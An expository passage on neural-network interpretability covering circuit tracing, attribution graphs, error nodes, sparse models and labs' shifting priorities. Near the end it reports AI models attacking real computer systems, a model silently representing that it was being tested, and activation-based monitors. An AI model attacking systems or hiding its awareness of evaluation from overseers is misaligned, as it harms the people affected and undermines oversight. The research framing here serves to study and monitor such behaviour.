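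The two experiments are not directly comparable, however. Astra had Python and the game's source code when it decompiled the written network, but neither when it described the trained ones. Goworek and colleagues do not report asking a model to decompile a trained network with both available. Some of the mechanics missing from Astra's descriptions may not be in the weights, since a network can learn to dodge bullets without representing who fires them. This explanation doesn't work for the whacking action, which the network has to choose at the right moment.

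Still, the difference in the weights suggests why written networks are easier to decompile. Astra seems to have designed a program and then encoded it as a network, so decompiling the network recovers that program. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) describes such networks as "programs in network form". It examined 21 transformers that another group had written for language tasks and found that 99% of their weights were exactly zero and 95% of the rest were small integers or powers of two. Ordinary training puts little pressure on a network to use so few nonzero weights or to give each unit a single function.

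A transformer with dense weights can still be reducible to a short program. Huang and colleagues also trained their transformers in the ordinary way, and some of them could be reduced to programs of three lines. But to find those programs, they had to run the models thousands of times and intervene on their connections, rather than just read the weights.

AI models may do better when a trained network contains a mechanism they already know. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 Python and the middle layers of small language models that predict one character at a time. In all 15 attempts, Claude's answer included the head that copies earlier text, which is a standard circuit. But Claude apparently guessed what the networks had learned from their data. It said the training language was English every time, although the three models had learned English, Japanese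 in Roman letters and Python code.

For many tasks, nobody knows a program that a network could have learned. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write weights for recognising handwritten digits without any images. Its networks averaged 49.6% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for matching each image to the average image of each digit and 96.7% for an ordinary trained network of the same size. Astra had designed detectors for strokes and loops, much as a person might, but the trained network evidently relies on many details that this design leaves out. A faithful program for the trained network would have to include those details, and may not be short.

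## Circuits of features: what they explain and what they leave out

Huang and colleagues' programs describe what a small transformer does on every input. Researchers who study larger language models mostly trace a circuit of latents for one prompt or one narrow kind of sentence. Some of these circuits convincingly explain how a commercial language model reaches particular answers, but nobody can use a circuit as a surrogate model to predict what the language model will do with an arbitrary new text.

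### Circuits for one kind of sentence

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for circuits that handle a whole set of similar inputs. To study verb agreement, they used pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", which a language model should continue with "has" and "have". For each latent, they wanted to know how much the model's preference for the right verb would change if the latent took its value from the other sentence. Rerunning the model for every latent would be slow, so they estimated the change:

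effect ≈ (activation on the other sentence − activation on this one) × slope

The slope is how fast the preference changes with that latent's activation. Suppose a "plural noun" latent has an activation of 0 on "The teacher" and 3 on "The teachers", and each unit of activation lowers the preference for "has" by 0.5. The estimated effect is 3 × −0.5 = −1.5. Marks and colleagues averaged these effects over many pairs and kept the latents with the largest average effects.

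In Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, about 100 latents accounted for most of the model's performance on these tasks. It took about 1,500 individual units to account for half.

They also used a circuit to correct a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses. In the training biographies, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier mostly learned to detect gender. A person then judged the latents in its circuit one at a time and switched off those that concerned gender, without needing a readable rule for the whole decision. On biographies with men and women in both jobs, accuracy rose from 62% to about 88%, and to 93% after some retraining.

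To find circuits like these, a researcher has to choose the behaviour in advance and write contrasting inputs. Attribution graphs, a later kind of circuit, need only a single prompt.

### Building an attribution graph

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) that a sparse autoencoder latent typically combines a great many units, each with its own nonlinearity. A circuit built from these latents can therefore become too large to study when it passes through a feedforward layer. Transcoders avoid this because their few active latents stand in for the whole layer.

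*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, developed this idea with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from one layer and helps to reconstruct the feedforward output of that layer and every later one. This shortens the circuits. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of latents that all represented Copenhagen, and the cross-layer version reduced the chain to latents in the first layer. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million latents, about 235 of which were active at each token.

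A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of all the feedforward layers and keeps the original attention heads. Its fidelity can be measured like that of any surrogate. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement gave the same top token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens do not inflate the figure. Still, a surrogate that disagrees with the original on half of these prompts is a poor basis for explaining it.

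The researchers therefore build a corrected version for each prompt. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin", they run the original model and record the difference between the true feedforward output and the transcoder's reconstruction at every layer and token. They add these differences back as error nodes. They also fix the attention weights and the factors that rescale the model's vectors at their values from that run. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original by construction, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way.

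The point of fixing these values is to make the remaining influences linear. A latent is active if its total input exceeds a threshold, and for this prompt the total is a plain sum:

input to a latent = sum over earlier nodes of (activation of the node) × (weight of the connection)

If a "Texas" latent has an activation of 2 and is connected to a "say Austin" latent with a weight of 0.5, the first contributes 1 to the second's input. The researchers can thus divide every latent's activity among its causes. The weights hold only for this prompt, because many connections run through attention heads, which attend to different positions in another text.

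Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the next step is pruning. The researchers rescale the connections into each node so that their sizes sum to 1, then multiply along every path to the output and add up the results. If A is the table of rescaled connections, the total influence of each node on every other is

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. The first term covers direct connections, the second covers paths with two steps, and so on.

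Suppose the output "Austin" gets 80% of its input from "say Austin" latents and 20% from error nodes. The "say Austin" latents get 50% from "Texas", 25% from "say a capital" and 25% from errors. "Texas" gets 60% from the word "Dallas" and 40% from errors, while "say a capital" gets everything from the word "capital". The influence of "Texas" on the output is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so pruning would keep it. But only 44% of the total influence traces back to words in the prompt (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 plus 0.8 × 0.25). The other 56% begins at error nodes, even though no node gets more than 40% of its input from errors.

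Ameisen and colleagues call the share that reaches the words the replacement score. On one representative prompt it was 0.61, compared with 0.37 for ordinary transcoders. They also report a more lenient completeness score, which counts each explained step even if an error node interrupts the path further back. The table shows how pruning affected this score for a prompt that asks for an acronym.

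| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Many pruned graphs are larger than these, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers label the latents and group those with similar roles to get a diagram that fits on a page.

### From Dallas to Austin

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), shows the finished diagram for the Dallas prompt. "Dallas" activates a group of latents for Texas, and "capital" activates a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both groups feed into latents that promote "Austin". A more direct route also links "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a memorised association.

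To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas group's activity in the original model with that of a California group, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model represents the state and uses it to find the capital. A surrogate that stored the pair "Dallas, Austin" would match the model's original answer but give no reason to expect "Sacramento" after such an edit.

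But these tests are fairly coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of latents and checked whether the effects went in the predicted direction. They typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect, and they kept the attention weights fixed during the edit. For individual latents, the influence scores from the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect that removing one latent had on another, where 1 would mean a perfectly predicted order.

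The researchers also made the same changes in the original model and in the corrected version. One layer later, the effects were similar in direction (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew quickly over further layers. A graph can therefore be roughly accurate about each step but still be unreliable for predicting how an early change will affect the final answer.

The Dallas example is also one of the successes. The companion paper reports that the researchers got a satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

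### Compared with a decision tree

The Texas latents show how a circuit avoids one problem that makes decision trees large. Suppose a model knows 1,000 cities in 50 states and can answer ten questions about a city's state, such as what its capital is. A tree that tests the city and the question needs 10,000 leaves, one for each pair. A circuit needs 1,000 connections from cities to states and 500 from states to answers. The circuit computes the state once and reuses it, which DeepRED's merged rules could not do.

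Circuits also provide stronger evidence about mechanism. Each connection in an attribution graph implies a prediction about the effect of changing a latent, which researchers can test on the original model. Trees can offer this advantage too, since Hada and colleagues used theirs to choose which units of an image network to switch off.

An attribution graph covers only one input, whereas a tree covers every input. If a tree contains the rule "if the city is in Texas and the question asks for the capital, answer Austin", a reader can apply it to Houston without running the model. From an attribution graph for a prompt about Dallas, the reader can make a reasonable guess about Houston, but someone has to build another graph to check it.

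The graph also ends in a weighted sum instead of a stated decision. It shows that certain latents raised the score for "Austin", but not which conditions were sufficient or how far the prompt could change before the answer changed. A person has to work out the rule from dozens of labelled nodes. This may partly explain why circuit tracing did not help GPT-5.1 recover the planted rules in *Pando*.

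Trees are also better at showing when an explanation depends on something being absent, because a path through a tree records negative test results, while an attribution graph shows only active latents. In Haiku, latents that promote "I can't answer that" are suppressed when the model recognises a name, so it answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because these latents are inactive. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Nobody would have found them from a single graph, because there were tens of millions of inactive latents to choose from.

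### From one prompt to ten thousand

Ameisen and colleagues came closest to a general circuit when they studied two-digit addition. The task has only 10,000 problems, from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99, so they could plot whether each latent is active for every problem instead of guessing from examples.

For 36 + 59, Haiku uses several routes at once. One works on the last digits, where a latent for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" promotes sums that end in 5. Another works with rough sizes and activates a latent for sums near 92. Together they single out 95. When the researchers suppressed the latents for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, which keeps the tens digit but has the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the final 9 gave 91, although the same pattern would have given 92.

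A short argument explains why the model needs the intermediate latents. Before its threshold, a latent adds up separate contributions from the two numbers, so its input is f(a) + g(b). Suppose one latent could detect that a sum is exactly 5. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But the inputs for those two problems add up to

f(1) + g(4) + f(2) + g(3),

which is also the total for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two inputs are both above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, so the latent would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. The model therefore has to recognise particular combinations first and then bring together the ones with the same sum.

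The connections among these latents make sense across the whole task. For example, latents that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from "6 + 9" and from "7 + 8". The description is global within its domain and consists of named intermediate results, but it is much longer than a program for addition because the model relies on many overlapping heuristics. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 latents were prominent on these problems.

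Outside such a narrow domain, general circuits have been much harder to read. The transcoder supplies a fixed weight between any two latents, apart from effects that pass through attention. But millions of latents share a space with far fewer dimensions, so their directions overlap, and many pairs have large weights even though they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues filter these out by multiplying each weight by the source latent's average activation when the target is active, with stronger activations of the target counting more. A weight of 5 between two latents that are never active together becomes 0, while a weight of 0.5 becomes 1 if the source averages 2 when the target is active.

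After this correction, many more of the strongest connections made sense, but the correction also hides suppression. If one latent always prevents another from becoming active, the two are never active together, so the filter removes an important connection. For the same reason, reading only the texts that activate a latent hid Friedman and colleagues' absence rules.

### What the error nodes hide

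An error node affects the output but has no label and no inputs, so the explanation stops there. For example, Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and it refused. They couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors.

This problem predates attribution graphs. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A circuit across many layers would need many such insertions. Neel Nanda replied that he agreed with the general point but thought it was hard to convert the loss in accuracy reliably into computing power.

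Error nodes at least show where in the network the reconstruction falls short, which a surrogate tree's mistakes do not. Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but in the 18-layer model the largest transcoder still missed about 11.5% of the feedforward output by the researchers' normalised measure. For Haiku the figure was 21.7%, despite three times as many latents. Although larger dictionaries improved reconstruction, they made the corrected version respond to edits less like the original, with effects that matched slightly less well in direction and much less well in size.

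A plausible circuit can also be an artefact of the method. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon because it did not correct for multiple comparisons. They cite reports that sparse autoencoders, and even methods based on intervention, can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights. They propose testing each explanation against specific alternatives. In the Dallas example, an obvious alternative is that any large disturbance in those layers would change the answer. The switch to Sacramento makes this explanation unlikely, since a random disturbance would rarely produce the capital of the right state.

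### Adding attention

Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph does not explain why the model attended to particular tokens. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the interesting step, that a head attended to that name because it came after "Aunt".

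Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When Haiku was asked what year World War II ended, the graph attributed its answer of "B" to the letter B in the list of options, and didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. The researchers found three latents by hand that seemed to mark the correct option, and interventions confirmed that they affected the answer.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to cover this step. It divides a head's attention score among pairs of latents, as Friedman and colleagues did, but only for latents active on one prompt. For Aunt Sally, we expect the pair with the largest share to combine "the current word is Aunt" with "the previous word was Aunt".

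A 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread applies these attributions to an attention head that helps with rhyme. On the word "gleam", the head attends to the line break after "dream". One of the latents involved represents an "ea" sound at the end of a line, whereas an ordinary induction head would match the same word in both places. To do the same, a rule about particular tokens would need a separate entry for every pair of rhyming words.

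Including pairs of latents makes the graph much larger. With 235 active latents at each position, a single head has about 55,000 pairs for every two positions. The relevant behaviour may also be spread over several heads, in which case the pairs for any one head could be misleading.

### The choice of parts

The quality of the feature dictionary limits the quality of the circuit. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent active on all twelve, but found none. Each "say during" latent covered only some of the contexts, and larger dictionaries divided the concept more finely. Absorption, in which a narrow latent activates in place of a general one on cases the general one should cover, leaves further gaps.

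The groups in the published diagrams are meant to fix this, but the researchers made them by hand, so two people could presumably draw different diagrams from the same graph. The researchers tried to cluster the latents automatically but found no method that could produce all the groupings they needed. They also did not measure how much of the model's behaviour the simplified diagrams account for, because the diagrams often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as latents for "this is a maths problem".

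The labels are also less reliable than they look. In the addition study, the team first labelled a "6 + 9" latent "the sum ends in 5", because the texts that activated it usually continued with a 5. They noticed the mistake only because they could check every addition problem, whereas no one could check every possible request to test a label such as "harmful requests".

Others have tried to make the grouping more systematic. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes an experiment in which one researcher began by annotating printed activations by hand for several days. The researcher then ran varied prompts about the same concepts and used each latent's pattern of responses to work out its role. This also addresses the reliance on a single prompt, since a latent that has the same role in many contexts is a better candidate for a general rule. Researchers from five organisations,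 including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have together replicated and extended attribution graphs and published the work on Neuronpedia.

A more radical answer is to interpret individual units directly, without the dictionary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on this too early. The evidence that units mix unrelated concepts came partly from InceptionV1, an old image network in which almost none of the last-layer units were easy to interpret. Ordinary improvements to its architecture, with the same size and training data, made 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the view as a working hypothesis, but also says that most units in language models with up to trillions of parameters can now be understood.

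In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that the units in language models are sparse and predictable, and that short descriptions fit them. Some units have more than one role. For example, a unit for Colorado occasionally responds to tornadoes. If these findings hold up, a circuit could use the model's own units and would need no error nodes for its feedforward layers. They conflict somewhat with the results of Ameisen and colleagues, who found that transcoder latents did substantially better than strongly active units on every measure of quality. Even with a clear description of every unit, someone would still have to combine millions of descriptions to explain a decision.

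### Training models to have small circuits

In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained small transformers on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. For a given task, they then removed as many parts as they could while keeping performance at a fixed level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary transformers that predict text equally well.

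One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One early unit detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first unit's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type. The circuit is close to a readable program, and because its nodes are the model's own parts, there is no separate dictionary that might misrepresent the model.

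Another circuit decides how many brackets to close at the end of a nested list. It measures depth by averaging over the text instead of counting. The researchers therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, which it did. Huang and colleagues' programs also obtained bracket counts from averages, but corrected for the length of the text.

OpenAI's researchers estimate that such transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones with the same ability. They also had trouble keeping circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. To try to explain an existing dense model, they trained sparse models together with connections to it, but they describe those results as preliminary. As with the Discrete Transformer, the readable model may not work the way an ordinary one does.

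### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from the long-term aim behind this work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes that aim as fully understanding a model's mechanisms by breaking the model into interpretable parts and working out how they interact. The team now favours research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

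Many of the reasons are practical. Newer models can do harder tasks without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output is becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic has also had to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems, and those investigations often depend on knowing what the model was representing when it acted. Lindsey adds that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has gone better.

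*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced one such translator, the natural language autoencoder. It uses two copies of the language model under study, one to turn an activation vector into a written description and the other to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

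This training does not directly reward true descriptions. In principle, the two copies could come to use the word "harbour" to mean that the user is a doctor, and the reconstruction would be just as good. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their main findings with other methods. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a simpler tool, the J++ lens, which uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts represented there. According to Lindsey, some of Anthropic's monitors now rely on tools that translate activations, but these tools are not reliable enough to be the main defence.

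By changing its priorities, the team conceded that it could not count on soon having a complete account of the model as labelled parts and their connections. Such an account was the nearest modern equivalent of the global description that Craven and Shavlik wanted from rule extraction. The change does not cast doubt on particular circuits, such as the one for Dallas, because their evidence comes from experiments on the model itself. It also does not show that a complete account is impossible, since a team can abandon a goal when other work becomes more urgent.

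Translation into text also covers less than a circuit or a tree. On the Dallas prompt, a good translation might show that the model represents Texas halfway through its layers. It would not show how the model got from Dallas to Texas, whether the answer depends on that step, or what the model would output for a different city.
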